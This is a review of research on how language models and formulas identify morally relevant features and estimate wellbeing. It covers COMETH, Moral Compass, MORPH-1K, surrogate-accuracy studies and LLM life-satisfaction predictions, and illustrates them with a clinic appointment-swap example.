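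| Judgement | Scenario share | Cluster share | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blame | 0.176 | 0.081 | 0.137 |
| Neutral | 0.235 | 0.332 | −0.081 |
| Support | 0.588 | 0.587 | 0.001 |

The contributions add up to about 0.06. COMETH assigns a scenario to the nearest cluster if the divergence is below 0.12, so the farmer scenario joins this one. If 12 of the 17 participants had blamed him, 3 had been neutral and 2 had supported him, the divergence would have been about 1.23, and COMETH would have assigned the scenario to a closer cluster or started a new one. It also merges clusters that become very similar.

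Morlat and colleagues chose the 0.12 threshold using simulated scenarios with 1,000 judgements each. Chance has a much larger effect with only 17 judgements. Even if the public would judge a scenario in exactly this cluster's proportions, a sample of 17 people would miss the threshold about one time in seven. Merging undoes some of these accidental splits, and the team reports that the clusters were stable across the thresholds it tried.

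### How well the features work

Each feature has a weight that shows how much it affects the match. In the euthanasia scenarios, for example, a feature for explicit consent points toward a cluster that people tended to support. Without the weights, accuracy typically fell to between a third and a half of its normal level.

For the farmer, the scores of the five clusters were 1.020, 0.437, −0.273, 0.740 and −1.685. COMETH turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to each score and dividing each result by the sum of all five. The prediction is correct, but the match is far from certain, since the first cluster gets 38% and the fourth gets 28%.

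It also depends on a doubtful fact, because the language model marked "armed attacker" as present although the scenario doesn't say that the stranger was armed or attacking anyone. Another example, "A father steals food to feed his starving children", is marked as theft from neighbours, from warehouses, from a fruit stall and from a cafeteria, and as theft during a disaster, none of which the sentence mentions. Morlat and colleagues present this example as evidence that the marks agree with what a human would say, but a careful reader would probably reject most of them. Because the features are named, a reader can see the invented attacker and delete that feature. Direct tests of feature-finding can show whether newer models invent fewer facts.

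The paper claims that COMETH matches the most common human judgement about 60% of the time, roughly double the 30% achieved by asking a language model directly. The 60% figure is sound, but the 30% is partly due to formatting. Llama, one of the three language models, often failed to return any of the three permitted answers, and the lower figure appears to count every such failure as a mistake.

Qwen, the largest of the three, always gave a valid answer, so it offers a cleaner comparison. These are its averages across the prompts that the team tried:

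| Action | Qwen asked directly | COMETH with Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Euthanasia | 15% | 67% |
| Killing to protect | 54% | 91% |
| Stealing | 34% | 79% |
| Illegal protest | 62% | 54% |
| Lying to support someone | 59% | 35% |
| Lying out of self-interest | 44% | 31% |
| All six | 45% | 59% |

COMETH did much better than Qwen on three actions and worse on the other three. On lying, COMETH did about as well as picking one of the three answers at random. It had human judgements of similar scenarios to learn from, while Qwen had none. The paper doesn't test how well Qwen would do with a few of those judgements in its prompt.

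Most of COMETH's errors arise when it uses features to choose a cluster. If it always chose the right one, its predictions would match the most common human judgement about 90% of the time. Better features might therefore help a lot, but features that the researchers assigned by hand gave the same average as the automatic ones, 59%. The hand-assigned features did much better on illegal protest (94% against 47%) and much worse on killing to protect (44% against 89%).

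### Meeting a new situation

Because the clusters come from people's judgements, COMETH can judge a new situation only by matching it to something people have already judged. None of the six actions resembles moving an appointment, so the clinic would first have to run its own survey. A survey on the same scale, with 50 versions of the swap and 17 judgements of each, would need 850 answers.

Even then, a swap might involve something the survey left out. If no version mentioned unpaid leave, no feature would represent it, and the program would assign Ben's case to whichever cluster best fitted his other features, because it always picks a cluster, however poor the fit. Morlat and colleagues suggest that a later version of the program could decline to answer or ask people when it is uncertain, though when asking is worth the trouble is a separate question.

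The method also needs scenarios in a consistent style. The first step worked better without a language model. Grouping the original sentences directly scored 0.976, where 1 is a perfect grouping, compared with at most 0.90 after a language model had rewritten them. The scenarios' wording is so uniform that there was little to simplify. Morlat and colleagues expect rewriting to matter more for varied text, and patients' emails would be varied.

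### A fixed form that a language model fills in

A designer can also fix the list of features and have a language model fill it in. Aijaz, Batra and colleagues did this in *Moral Compass*, a 2025 conference paper from the group behind ApplE. ApplE needed a person to enter every consequence and score. For *Moral Compass*, the team chose the features with ethicists and used language models to extract them from 13,576 real dilemmas that people had posted on Reddit.

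The language model fills in a form with fields for the action, who does it and whom it affects, the consequence, the intention, and the ethical principles that the action upholds or violates. Some fields take a few words of free text. Others have a short list of options. For example, severity must be mild, moderate or significant. This structure limits what the model can make up and makes thousands of cases comparable.

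The team then computes an ethics score as a weighted sum of values for the consequences, the principles and the intention. One of its examples is the trolley problem, in which someone can divert a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, diverting it scores:

0.6 × (−0.2) + 0.3 × (−0.7) + 0.1 × 1 = −0.23

Scores near 0 count as morally grey. The team assigned this case to medical ethics, where the grey zone normally runs from −0.2 to 0.2. With that range, diverting the trolley would be judged wrong. But the algorithm widens the zone when the values in a case vary a lot. Here it widens to ±0.26, so the verdict changes to grey.

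Small errors in extraction can have the same effect. In a comparison of five language models, the most accurate model differed from human scores by 0.2 on average, on a scale from −1 to 1. An error of that size in the value for consequences would lower the total to −0.35, which is outside the grey zone as the paper calculates it.

Eight ethicists checked 32 of the cases and rated the extracted features from 1 to 5. Aijaz and colleagues report that the ethicists agreed relatively well with the language model, but acknowledge that 32 cases may be too few to generalise from. The language model also filled in the moral verdicts, so a program that learned from this dataset would learn mainly from those. However, the team found that the verdicts largely agreed with top Reddit comments on a sample of 1,000 cases.

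For the clinic, a form like this would solve one problem that the JUNO-style agent could not. The consequence field takes free text, so a language model that read Ben's email could enter "Ben loses wages" even if no one had planned for unpaid leave. However, the dataset has only one consequence field per case, with one severity and one rating of good or bad. The swap ends Ana's pain and costs Ben a day's pay, so the language model would have to combine both consequences in that field or leave one out.

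## How well language models pick out what matters

When a language model fills in a list of features, the verdict can depend only on what the model lists. COMETH's language model listed an armed attacker who wasn't in the story, and a model that reads a patient's file could just as easily leave out a train ticket. Several teams have tested how well language models pick out the relevant features, and their results differ a good deal, partly because they gave the models different material to read.

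### Stories that come already sorted

Most tests use vignettes, which are short written cases that pose a moral question. Whoever writes a vignette has to decide which facts to include, and that is much of the work that a test of moral sensitivity should leave to the model. *Discerning What Matters* calls such vignettes "pre-highlighted" and identifies five editorial moves behind them:

- The writer keeps only details that obviously matter morally, and cuts the background.
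- Words such as "steal", "lie" and "save" show at once what is at stake.
- The story takes the form of a dilemma, usually with a choice between two options at the end.
- The writer leaves out things that catch the eye but don't matter, such as the weather, the décor or brand names.
- Readers expect a writer to mention things for a reason, so they assume that every remaining detail matters.

In one published vignette, a nurse called Mei could adopt a digital system for patient records. The text states outright that the system makes records faster to access and that, as a side effect, some elderly patients feel uncomfortable with it, so readers don't have to infer the benefit, the drawback or how they are related.

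In a pre-highlighted version of the clinic case, the question might be whether the clinic should break its promise to Ben, who would lose a day's pay, to spare Ana nine days of severe pain. A model that lists the promise, the lost pay and the pain as what matters has only repeated details from the question. The clinic's agent would instead get two booking records, a message in which Ana also complains about the parking, and an email in which Ben mentions his unpaid leave after asking about his insurance number.

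### Published vignettes and cluttered ones

*Discerning What Matters* reports two experiments on how much the vignettes help. Six language models, all from 2024 or early 2025, and human respondents filled in the same form, which covered features, weights, reasons, a conclusion and missing information.

The first experiment used 12 vignettes from published datasets, including the one about Mei. For the second, the team took stories from an unpublished collection and had GPT-4o remove morally loaded language and surround the relevant features with irrelevant details. A moral philosopher then chose the best 12.

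In one of the new vignettes, Ethan volunteers for a cat rescue and visits a home that might adopt a cat. It is a warm day, it has recently rained, and he can hear a train. Boxes and bags cover the floors. Three thin children in threadbare clothes try to hug him. He reports that the home is unsuitable for a cat and describes what he saw to his boss, who tells him not to mention it to anyone else. The children's welfare is presumably the main issue, but the vignette never uses the word "neglect".

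Assessors recruited online (590 in the first experiment and 586 in the second) then compared the answers in pairs. For each pair, they chose the answer that better identified the relevant features, and they answered a similar question about each of the other four tasks. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turned these choices into a score for each system. The gap between two scores gives the chance that one system's answer beats the other's:

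probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^(B's score − A's score))

The team set the score of lay people (respondents who weren't philosophers) at 0. On the published vignettes, GPT-4o scored 0.33 for finding features, so assessors would prefer its answer over a lay person's about 58% of the time. On the new vignettes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored −0.35, or about 41%. The table converts all the statistically significant scores the same way.

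| Model | Win rate on published vignettes | Win rate on new vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No significant difference |
| o1 | 56% | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Four models beat lay people on the published vignettes, but none did on the new ones, and three did worse than lay people there. The differences are modest. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet would win about two in five comparisons with lay people.

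The models were weakest at finding and weighting the features. On the new vignettes, no model differed significantly from lay people in giving reasons for the features it identified or in reaching a clear conclusion. Gemini 1.5 Flash was worse than lay people at finding features but better at identifying what further information would help.

In the first experiment, the team picked the best of four to six lay people's answers to each vignette, favouring those with substantive features and persuasive reasons. For each model, it used the first of five answers, which were mostly alike. The models were therefore compared with something closer to the best person in a small group than the average person, which makes their wins in the first experiment more impressive and their losses in the second less damning. Selection doesn't explain why the results reversed, because the team selected human answers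 in both experiments.

Clutter may not fully explain the reversal either. The published vignettes may have been in the models' training data, but the new ones were not. The assessors also changed, from mostly North American to mostly British. GPT-4o, one of the three models that held up on the new vignettes, had helped write them.

The assessors' preferences are also an uncertain guide to who was right. The second experiment included professional philosophers, who did no better than lay people on any of the five tasks. Lay people may be just as good at this, or lay assessors may not recognise a better answer. The style of an answer could also have influenced them. On average, 72% to 73% of assessors agreed on the winner of a comparison, but with around 8 to 12 assessors per comparison, choosing at random would give an average majority of 61% to 64%.

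Still, the experiments give good reason to distrust scores from published vignettes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can go from slightly better than a well-chosen lay answer to clearly worse, so a high score on tidy cases is weak evidence of how a model would handle Ben's email. The experiments are weaker evidence about current models, which are several generations newer.

### Adding irrelevant detail to a thousand cases

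Largely the same researchers tested newer models and reached a more optimistic conclusion in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026). They introduced MORPH-1K, a benchmark that compares a model's answers to clean and cluttered versions of the same case, to separate the effect of the clutter from the effect of a new story.

The method needs no human answers for comparison. Kilov and colleagues argue that such answers are expensive, and increasingly unreliable because some paid survey takers now let AI write them. Using another language model as the judge would be circular, since the judge would need the ability being tested.

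GPT-5.4 wrote the cases to cover the categories of Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that sorts moral concerns into five pairs: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, and sanctity and degradation. The team kept 1,000 cases and added three kinds of clutter:

- an unrelated short story before the case, which could be pleasant, neutral or unpleasant
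- irrelevant details within the case
- an unrelated earlier conversation with a chatbot

In one case, the Patel family meets every New Year to divide up the care of its older members. Anika wants to drop the ritual and pay an agency instead. The cluttered version adds that she works as a nurse, a clock is ticking and a spoon taps a glass in the kitchen. Two experts checked a sample of 30 cluttered cases and agreed almost entirely that the additions were irrelevant.

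Eight models, all released between February and April 2026, listed the morally relevant features of each version three times. Another model then turned the features into vectors, which are long lists of numbers that represent meaning. The team compared vectors by cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when two texts mean similar things. To compare two lists, it found the closest match for each feature and averaged the results:

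similarity of list A to list B = average, over the features in A, of the highest similarity to any feature in B

Kilov and colleagues calculated this in both directions because the lists often had different lengths. To set a floor for each model, they also compared its answers across 500 pairs of unrelated cases and took the average score, which ranged from 0.57 to 0.69 between models. Clean and cluttered versions of the same case averaged much higher, between 0.80 and 0.86. A far smaller and older model, included as a check, fell to around the floor in several conditions, so the measure can detect a serious failure.

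It may not detect a smaller one. Suppose a model reads a version of the swap without clutter and lists Ana's pain, the promise to Ben and Ben's lost pay. When clutter is added, it lists only Ana's suffering and the clinic's confirmation. The similarities in the table are invented.

| Feature in the clean version | Closest match in the cluttered version | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's pain | Ana's suffering | 0.90 |
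| The promise to Ben | The clinic's confirmation | 0.85 |
| Ben's lost pay | The clinic's confirmation | 0.50 |

The average is 0.75, well above every model's floor, even though the model left out Ben's pay. In longer lists, an omission lowers the average even less. If seven features match at 0.9 and the best match for an eighth is 0.5, the average is 0.85, which is about what the best models scored.

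Clutter significantly changed the length of the lists in 34 of the 40 combinations of model and condition. Kilov and colleagues think the models mostly divided the same content into more or fewer items, but they acknowledge that some of the changes could be real moral differences that the measure is too coarse to detect. They don't report whether the lists got longer or shorter, so a reader can't tell whether clutter tended to make features disappear.

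A more demanding test would compare the scores with a ceiling as well as a floor. The ceiling would be the score for two lists from the same clean case, which would fall below 1 because language models rarely give exactly the same answer twice. A ceiling of 0.86 would mean the clutter had almost no effect, while a ceiling of 0.95 would mean it had a noticeable one.

A list can be perfectly stable and still be wrong. Kilov and colleagues give the example of a model that produces generic content for every case. If it always answered "harm, fairness and autonomy", it would get a perfect stability score whatever the case was. A model that overlooks Ben's pay in both versions of the swap would be just as stable. The team relies on earlier studies of clean vignettes, including its own, to show that models start from good answers, but those studies tested older models on other cases. The team recommends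 occasional checks on the quality of the answers.

The clean cases also already highlight what matters. GPT-5.4 was asked for "a clear moral tension", and the selection favoured the cases that expressed their moral concerns most clearly. The Patel case ends by stating its dilemma, which is whether respect for the family's structure is an obligation in itself or whether loyalty can mean changing inherited roles. Adding clutter restores the background and the eye-catching details but leaves in the loaded words and the dilemma. In the 2025 experiment, the team had GPT-4o remove the loaded words too.

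The two sets of results are therefore compatible. Newer models may be good at ignoring a ticking clock when the rest of the text makes clear what is at stake, but still struggle when it doesn't. They may also be better than the 2025 models in both cases. Giving them the story about Ethan and the cat rescue would be a more direct test.

### When extra detail should change the answer

MORPH-1K tests whether models keep the same answer when they should, but an agent also has to change its answer when a relevant fact changes. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested 22 models on dilemmas in which one of two actions breaks a moral rule, such as "do not kill". They then added three kinds of context. In the example below, a gang is holding hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. The last column shows how far people moved towards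 breaking the rule across 20 such dilemmas.

| Kind of context | What changes in the hostage case | Average shift among people |
|---|---|---|
| Consequences | Killing the leader could prevent deaths and further crimes | 8 points |
| Emotion | A recording carries the hostages' screams and pleas | 11 points |
| Relationship | The hostages are your own family | 12 points |

Each model answered every version 60 times, to limit the effect of the question's wording and the order of the options. Nearly all the models shifted towards breaking the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. For example, a model that chose to kill the leader in 20% of its answers to the basic version might do so in 25% to 35% after the change. Models that were stricter to begin with shifted about as much as the others.

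Whether such a shift is an error depends on what the new text adds. The basic version already includes the hostages' rescue, so repeating that lives are at stake shouldn't change the answer. But the gang's further crimes are new information that a utilitarian should take into account. Sauter and Schirmer intended to keep the core outcomes fixed, but in this example the added crimes change them slightly.

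The emotional version is harder to judge. Anyone would assume that hostages are terrified, so a recording of their screams mostly makes a known fact more vivid. A change in the verdict would then be a mistake on any theory that counts suffering by its severity. In other cases, a vivid description is evidence. If Ana writes that she cried all night, the agent learns something about her pain. But if Ben is in the same pain and writes only "my back is bad", an agent that favours Ana is responding to her prose. A clinic could test for this by rewriting Ana's message in flat language with the same facts and checking whether the verdict changes.

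Whether a relationship matters morally depends on the moral theory and on who is acting. A strict utilitarian counts a stranger's life the same as a brother's. Many other people think family members have special obligations to one another, but even they would object if a scheduling agent gave Ana the slot because she was the manager's sister.

People's judgements shifted in the same direction as the models', but this doesn't show whether either was right. The survey asked 132 participants, mostly young and European, for their gut reactions. They responded most to relationships, while most of the models responded most to consequences. In one case, people became moderately more willing to ban a controversial user from a social media platform when the description mentioned the harm this would prevent. Some models went from never choosing the ban to always choosing it.

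Agreement with people on the basic dilemmas also did not reliably predict agreement about context. GPT-4o mini agreed with the survey on 65% of the basic dilemmas, the highest rate of any model. OpenHermes 2.5 agreed on only 35%, yet its shifts followed people's most closely for emotional changes. Many of these comparisons are uncertain, because with 20 dilemmas a correlation below about 0.45 could easily be due to chance.

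Sauter and Schirmer note that they didn't test how the models react to irrelevant additions. Some of the shift could therefore come from the extra text itself, although random noise would probably not push nearly every model in the same direction. A model that ignored all new details would score perfectly on MORPH-1K, and one that reacted to everything would look sensitive to context. Making a relevant and an irrelevant change to the same case would be more informative. For example, the clinic could tell the agent in one version that Ben has taken unpaid leave, which should affect the verdict, and in another that he has taken up tennis, which should not.

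Developers can also adjust how strongly a model reacts to context. Sauter and Schirmer took the difference between a model's internal activity on the basic and the changed versions, then added or subtracted it while the model was answering. This raised or lowered the model's sensitivity to context, but reduced its scores on tests of other abilities by 1 to 3 percentage points. They tried it on only one small model. The technique could make a scheduling agent less responsive to emotional language, but someone would first have to decide how responsive it should be.

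### What models miss and what they imagine

A test needs an answer key to count the relevant things a model overlooks, which stability and sensitivity don't measure. Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, built one from more than 250,000 labels by nearly 700 people. These annotators marked which of the five moral foundations each text expressed, across more than 100,000 tweets, Reddit comments and passages from news articles. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick then did the same task.

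The annotators often disagreed. A majority vote would ignore differences in their reliability, so Skorski and Landowska estimated the right label and each annotator's reliability together. For each possible label, they multiplied its frequency by the probability of each annotator's response if that label were correct.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of texts express care. One annotator marks 60% of those texts as expressing care and another marks 40%, and each wrongly marks 5% of the rest. The first annotator marks a particular text as expressing care and the second doesn't.

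- If the text expresses care: 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.072
- If it doesn't: 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.038

The probability that the text expresses care is 0.072 / (0.072 + 0.038), or about 65%. The vote was tied, but the annotator who marked the text as expressing care gets more weight, because these annotators overlook something that is present far more often than they mark something that is absent.

By this standard, the models typically ranked among the best quarter of annotators. On average, they missed 19.4% of the moral values in the texts, while people missed 52.7%. They also had more false alarms, at 16.1% compared with 10.1%. If 100 out of 1,000 texts express a particular value, these rates lead to the following results:

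| | Found | Missed | False alarms | Share of marks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 81 | 19 | 145 | 36% |
| Annotators | 47 | 53 | 91 | 34% |

The models find many more of the relevant texts than people do, and their marks are about as trustworthy. This probably suits the clinic if a member of staff reads the list, because crossing out an irrelevant feature is easier than thinking of a missing one. Irrelevant features are more dangerous if a formula turns the list directly into a verdict.

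The answer key is an estimate, however, and comes partly from the models. Skorski and Landowska treated each model as one more annotator when they estimated the labels. They also looked at texts in which a model found much more moral content than people had, and an independent expert agreed with the model in most of them. In one of these texts, a commenter asks whether the French president should get rid of Algeria's dictator and complains that France did little for the uprisings of 2010 to 2012. Claude marked care, fairness and authority, while no annotator had marked anything. Claude's reading is plausible, but it goes beyond the commenter's words. The annotators had been warned in training against "unfounded speculation about authorial intent", so caution may explain some of their misses.

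The task is also easier than the clinic's because its five categories are broad and a model doesn't have to identify which fact in a text matters or what decision it bears on. A model can recognise that Ben's email expresses a concern about fairness without working out that his unpaid leave counts against the swap.

### The feature identification problem

Kierans and colleagues say there is no general method for identifying morally relevant features. As an example, they cite Kwon and colleagues, who had GPT-4 propose features from many variations of the same story. Kierans's group accepts that this works in a controlled setting but says it doesn't carry over to new situations.

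They distinguish two tasks that people often confuse when testing models: predicting how a given population would judge a question, and reaching a judgement by applying a given moral theory's principles to the relevant features. A model can succeed at either and fail at the other. The annotator study is closer to the first task, since it measures whether models recognise what people care about. Kierans and colleagues examined nine benchmarks and found none that combined a shared vocabulary for moral norms with checks on the model's reasoning and on its choice of relevant features.

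Software can propose features for an unfamiliar case, so the claim that no general method exists is too strong if it is meant to rule this out. Every model in the 2025 experiments and in MORPH-1K proposed features from a single story, without first seeing variations of it. Some of the lists beat hand-picked human answers. A clinic could ask a language model about a request unlike any the clinic has had before and get a usable list.

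The claim holds up much better if a method has to come with known accuracy. Each of the tests depends on somebody's judgement about relevance:

- The assessors in *Discerning What Matters* could reward a feature that the designers hadn't expected, which partly answers the objection that tests cover only what their designers thought of. But they only compared two answers at a time, so if both had overlooked Ben's pay, neither would have lost.
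- MORPH-1K doesn't need a list of relevant features, but somebody has to certify that the additions are irrelevant. Anika's job is supposed to be clutter, yet the family is deciding who should look after its older members, and it could well matter that she is a nurse.
- Sauter and Schirmer chose three kinds of context in advance.
- Skorski and Landowska worked with five categories of moral concern, and a consideration outside them wouldn't count as a miss.

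Kierans and colleagues propose writing down moral theories in a standard form, with help from experts, because many theories specify what is relevant. This would probably help with general categories, such as promises or effects on wellbeing, but no moral theory covers train tickets specifically. To see that Ben's ticket matters, the agent has to know that cheap tickets are often valid for one train only and that Ben may not be able to afford another. Language models contain more of this knowledge about trains and money than any moral theory does.

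The clinic could get closer to a real answer key than these benchmarks do, because it later learns what it overlooked. It could take a hundred past swaps, collect the problems that patients reported afterwards, and count how many a language model lists from only what was on file before the decision. If Ben's complaint about his wages is among those problems and the model didn't list lost pay, that counts as a miss, even if no one had thought of it in advance. The count would still leave out people who never complained, such as a patient who waited an extra week without knowing that Ben had taken the next free slot.

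## Who estimates wellbeing more accurately

A clinic that knows about Ben's lost pay still needs a number for how much worse off the swap would leave him. That number could come from Ben, someone answering on his behalf, a designer's formula, or a model trained on other people's data.

Researchers have mostly tested different sources of wellbeing estimates separately and against different standards. They compare forecasts of feelings with the feelings people later report, relatives' guesses with the patient's own choices, and language models' predictions with people's ratings of their own lives. All three comparisons treat the person's own answer as correct, so they measure how far other estimates differ from it but not whether it was right.

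### Present feelings and forecasts

Ana rates the pain she is in now, but Ben's rating is a prediction of how he would feel about waiting nine more days. Psychologists call such predictions affective forecasts and have found that people often get them wrong.

*Do We Know What We Enjoy?* says that people usually know whether an experience will be pleasant or unpleasant but tend to overestimate how strongly they will feel and for how long, which is known as the impact bias. In one of the two experiments in *Be optimistic or be cautious?*, 96 people predicted how they would feel about the outcome of an allocation decision. For a good outcome, they predicted an average of 6.9 for positive feelings and later reported 6.3. For a bad outcome, they predicted 6.0 for negative feelings and reported 5.5. The usual size of the bias is uncertain because some researchers have criticised the methods used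 to study it, as *Negative Valence Effect in Affective Forecasting* notes.

Even moderate errors matter if a model multiplies intensity by duration. If Ben predicts 4 points of discomfort for nine days but feels 3 points for six days, his actual loss is 18 point-days, half the 36 he predicted.

Moeck, Grewal and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, studied ordinary days instead of special events. For a week, 209 adults in eastern Australia rated feelings such as relaxed, sad and anxious from 0 to 100, up to nine times a day. Each evening they rated the day as a whole and predicted the next one. Before the week began, they also predicted how they would feel over the whole week.

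| Average rating | Predicted for the week | Predicted for the next day | Recalled in the evening | Rated in the moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive feelings | 46.7 | 46.6 | 44.6 | 43.4 |
| Negative feelings | 39.7 | 29.5 | 29.5 | 23.7 |

On average, people's predictions of the next day's negative feelings almost exactly matched what they later recalled, but both were about 6 points higher than the ratings they gave during the day. People may remember bad moments more readily, or they may have skipped the daytime surveys when they were upset. They answered 71% of those surveys, compared with 89% of the evening ones. A strict hedonist would use the ratings given in the moment, so even an accurate forecast of what Ben will remember could overstate his loss.

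Forecasts of negative feelings predicted differences between people better than changes in one person from day to day. Someone whose forecasts were 10 points higher than another person's tended to feel about 8 points worse. But when someone's forecast was 10 points above their own usual forecast, their ratings the next day were only about 2.5 points higher than usual.

If Ana and Ben both overestimated by the same proportion, the errors wouldn't change which of them had more at stake. The clinic has a bigger problem if it compares Ana's present pain with Ben's predicted distress, because the impact bias affects only his estimate. It could reduce his forecast by the average overestimate, but that would make the forecast less accurate if Ben had underestimated his distress. Moeck and colleagues cite studies in which people underestimated their feelings, such as how bad it would feel to be left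 out by others.

### Answers from relatives and doctors

Surrogates, who make medical decisions for patients who can't, are the best-studied example of people answering for someone else. In a typical study, patients say whether they would want a treatment such as resuscitation in an imaginary situation, and their surrogates separately predict their answers. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a systematic review, combined 16 such studies, covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates were right 68% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

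Surrogates were no more accurate about a patient's treatment preferences if the patient had chosen them or had discussed those preferences with them beforehand. But some small studies suggest that talking helps. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists two. In a 1994 study of 50 pairs led by Sulmasy, earlier discussion was associated with a 29% increase in accuracy. In a 1997 study of 60 pairs led by Matheis-Kraft, surrogates did better after listening to the patient talk about their values. However, *I Wish I Knew* cites later research on couples in which planning for future care did not predict how well people knew their partner's preferences.

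A high rate of agreement can also be misleading when most patients want the same thing. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios* reports 76.5% agreement overall. In one scenario about a clot-dissolving drug, 96% of surrogates correctly predicted the patient's choice. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so anyone who always answered "yes" would have been right 97.5% of the time.

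Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the drug scenario, 97.5% of the surrogates also answered "yes", so chance agreement was 95.1%. Kappa was therefore (0.960 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951), or about 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Kappa was −0.02 in the worst of the four scenarios.

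Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, compared surrogates with a rule that uses no information about the individual patient. The rule predicts that patients want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and that otherwise they don't. On the same cases, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates 78.4%. The researchers think these scenarios were easier than the ones they had to leave out, which would explain why the surrogates scored above their usual 68%. They also note that doctors predict patients' choices even less accurately than surrogates do.

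Surrogates may judge wrongly because they cannot fully set aside their own wishes, as *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found, or because they feel differently about risk. Written records can be wrong too. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which the care orders in patients' files matched their stated preferences only 30.2% of the time. An agent that inferred preferences from those files would have repeated their errors.

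These studies concern yes-or-no choices about treatment, mostly life-saving, so they don't show how well anyone could rate the effect of a nine-day delay. Still, if relatives do no better than a rule about what most people want, Ben's wife may not be much better than a stranger at guessing how much he would mind waiting, except that she probably knows about the unpaid leave.

### A care robot's formula

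Designers can also write a formula that estimates wellbeing from things a machine can observe. Ramanayake and Nallur did this in *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (2024) for a simulated robot that reminds an elderly resident to take medicine. If the resident skips a dose, the robot can remind them again, record the incident, or report it to a care worker.

The formula uses the number of consecutive missed doses and the medicine's impact, which is 1 for something like a painkiller, 2 for blood pressure medicine and 3 for insulin. These two numbers determine the shape of a probability curve, called a gamma distribution, over possible levels of wellbeing. The robot uses the most likely level, where the curve peaks:

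wellbeing = −1 + (a − 1) × b

b = e^(−2.65 − missed doses / 2) + 0.01

The value of a is 10 for an impact of 1, 4.5 for an impact of 2 and 1.65 for an impact of 3. If the resident skips one painkiller and the robot only records it, b is e^(−3.15) + 0.01, or about 0.053. Wellbeing is then −1 + 9 × 0.053, or about −0.52. If the robot reports the incident instead, the formula removes the minus sign. The table shows further results, before the program rounds them to steps of 0.05.

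| Medicine | Doses missed in a row | Wellbeing if the robot records it | Wellbeing if the robot reports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painkiller | 1 | −0.52 | 0.52 |
| Painkiller | 3 | −0.77 | 0.77 |
| Blood pressure medicine | 1 | −0.82 | 0.82 |
| Insulin | 1 | −0.97 | 0.97 |

These numbers depend on several assumptions. The impact score reflects danger to health, not how the resident feels. A hedonist might well reverse the order of the painkiller and the blood pressure tablet, because a resident who skips the painkiller may be in pain all afternoon, while one who skips the tablet may notice no difference. The formula also has no input for side effects or for the resident's reason for refusing.

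The score for reporting is based on the assumption that a care worker's help does exactly as much good as the missed dose would do harm. Reporting therefore scores higher in worse situations, even if the care worker arrives too late. The resident may also feel humiliated, but this affects only a separate autonomy score, which is −0.7 for reporting.

Each earlier follow-up counts as an eighth of a missed dose if the robot now snoozes, a quarter if it issues a reminder and a third if it follows up. Issuing a reminder also adds a fixed bonus of 0.5. The score is the same whether the resident finds the reminders comforting or maddening.

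The resident was a simulated agent, so there was no real person's wellbeing to check the formula against. Two ethicists rated the robot's behaviour, mostly between 3 and 5 out of 5, but that behaviour also depended on fixed rules and the opinions of an experienced care practitioner. Ramanayake and Nallur describe the system as deliberately simplified and say that real use would require accurate utility models. They argue that its rules and utility estimates can make up for each other's weaknesses, but this would not help an agent that relied only on the wellbeing number.

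### Learning what most people find pleasant

A learned model estimates wellbeing from patterns in data. An early example is the utilitarianism task in ETHICS, a set of moral tests for language models that *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* introduced (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020). Online workers wrote pairs of short scenarios and ranked them by how pleasant they would be for the person involved. One pair compares eating an apple that turns out to be sour with eating a laundry detergent capsule.

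The workers ranked the scenarios from the viewpoint of a typical person in the United States. Other workers then re-ranked them, and the team removed scenarios on which people substantially disagreed. About 23,000 pairs remained. A model learned to give each scenario a number, and its accuracy was the share of pairs it put in the right order.

This may work for sour apples, but the team removed the kind of disagreement that makes Ben's case difficult, where some people would happily wait nine more days and others would be miserable. A model that learned the typical reaction would give both groups the same score unless the text explained the difference. The rankings, like a CP-net, also record an order but not the size of the differences.

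### Predicting life satisfaction with language models

More recent studies have compared language models' estimates with people's own ratings. Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating human well-being with large language models*, used the World Values Survey, in which people rate how satisfied they are with their lives as a whole. They gave four models the profiles of 64,000 people from 64 countries, including income, health, employment and beliefs, and had the models rate each person's life satisfaction.

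The language models' estimates differed from people's own ratings by an average of 1.57 to 1.80 points on a roughly ten-point scale. Two standard statistical methods were off by 1.37 points, but the comparison favours them because they were trained on other respondents' ratings and the language models were not. The prompt asked the language models for a number from 0 to 10, but the survey question used a scale of 1 to 10, which may have added to their error.

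The errors were largest for people with low satisfaction, particularly those who rated their lives at 4 or below. They were also larger in poorer countries and in countries where fewer people use the internet. After adjusting for individual characteristics, average satisfaction by country ranged from 2.1 points below the US level to 1.0 above it, but the models' estimates mostly stayed within half a point of it. The models overestimated satisfaction in Ethiopia, Zimbabwe, Nigeria and Kenya, and failed to predict the unusually high satisfaction in much of Latin America.

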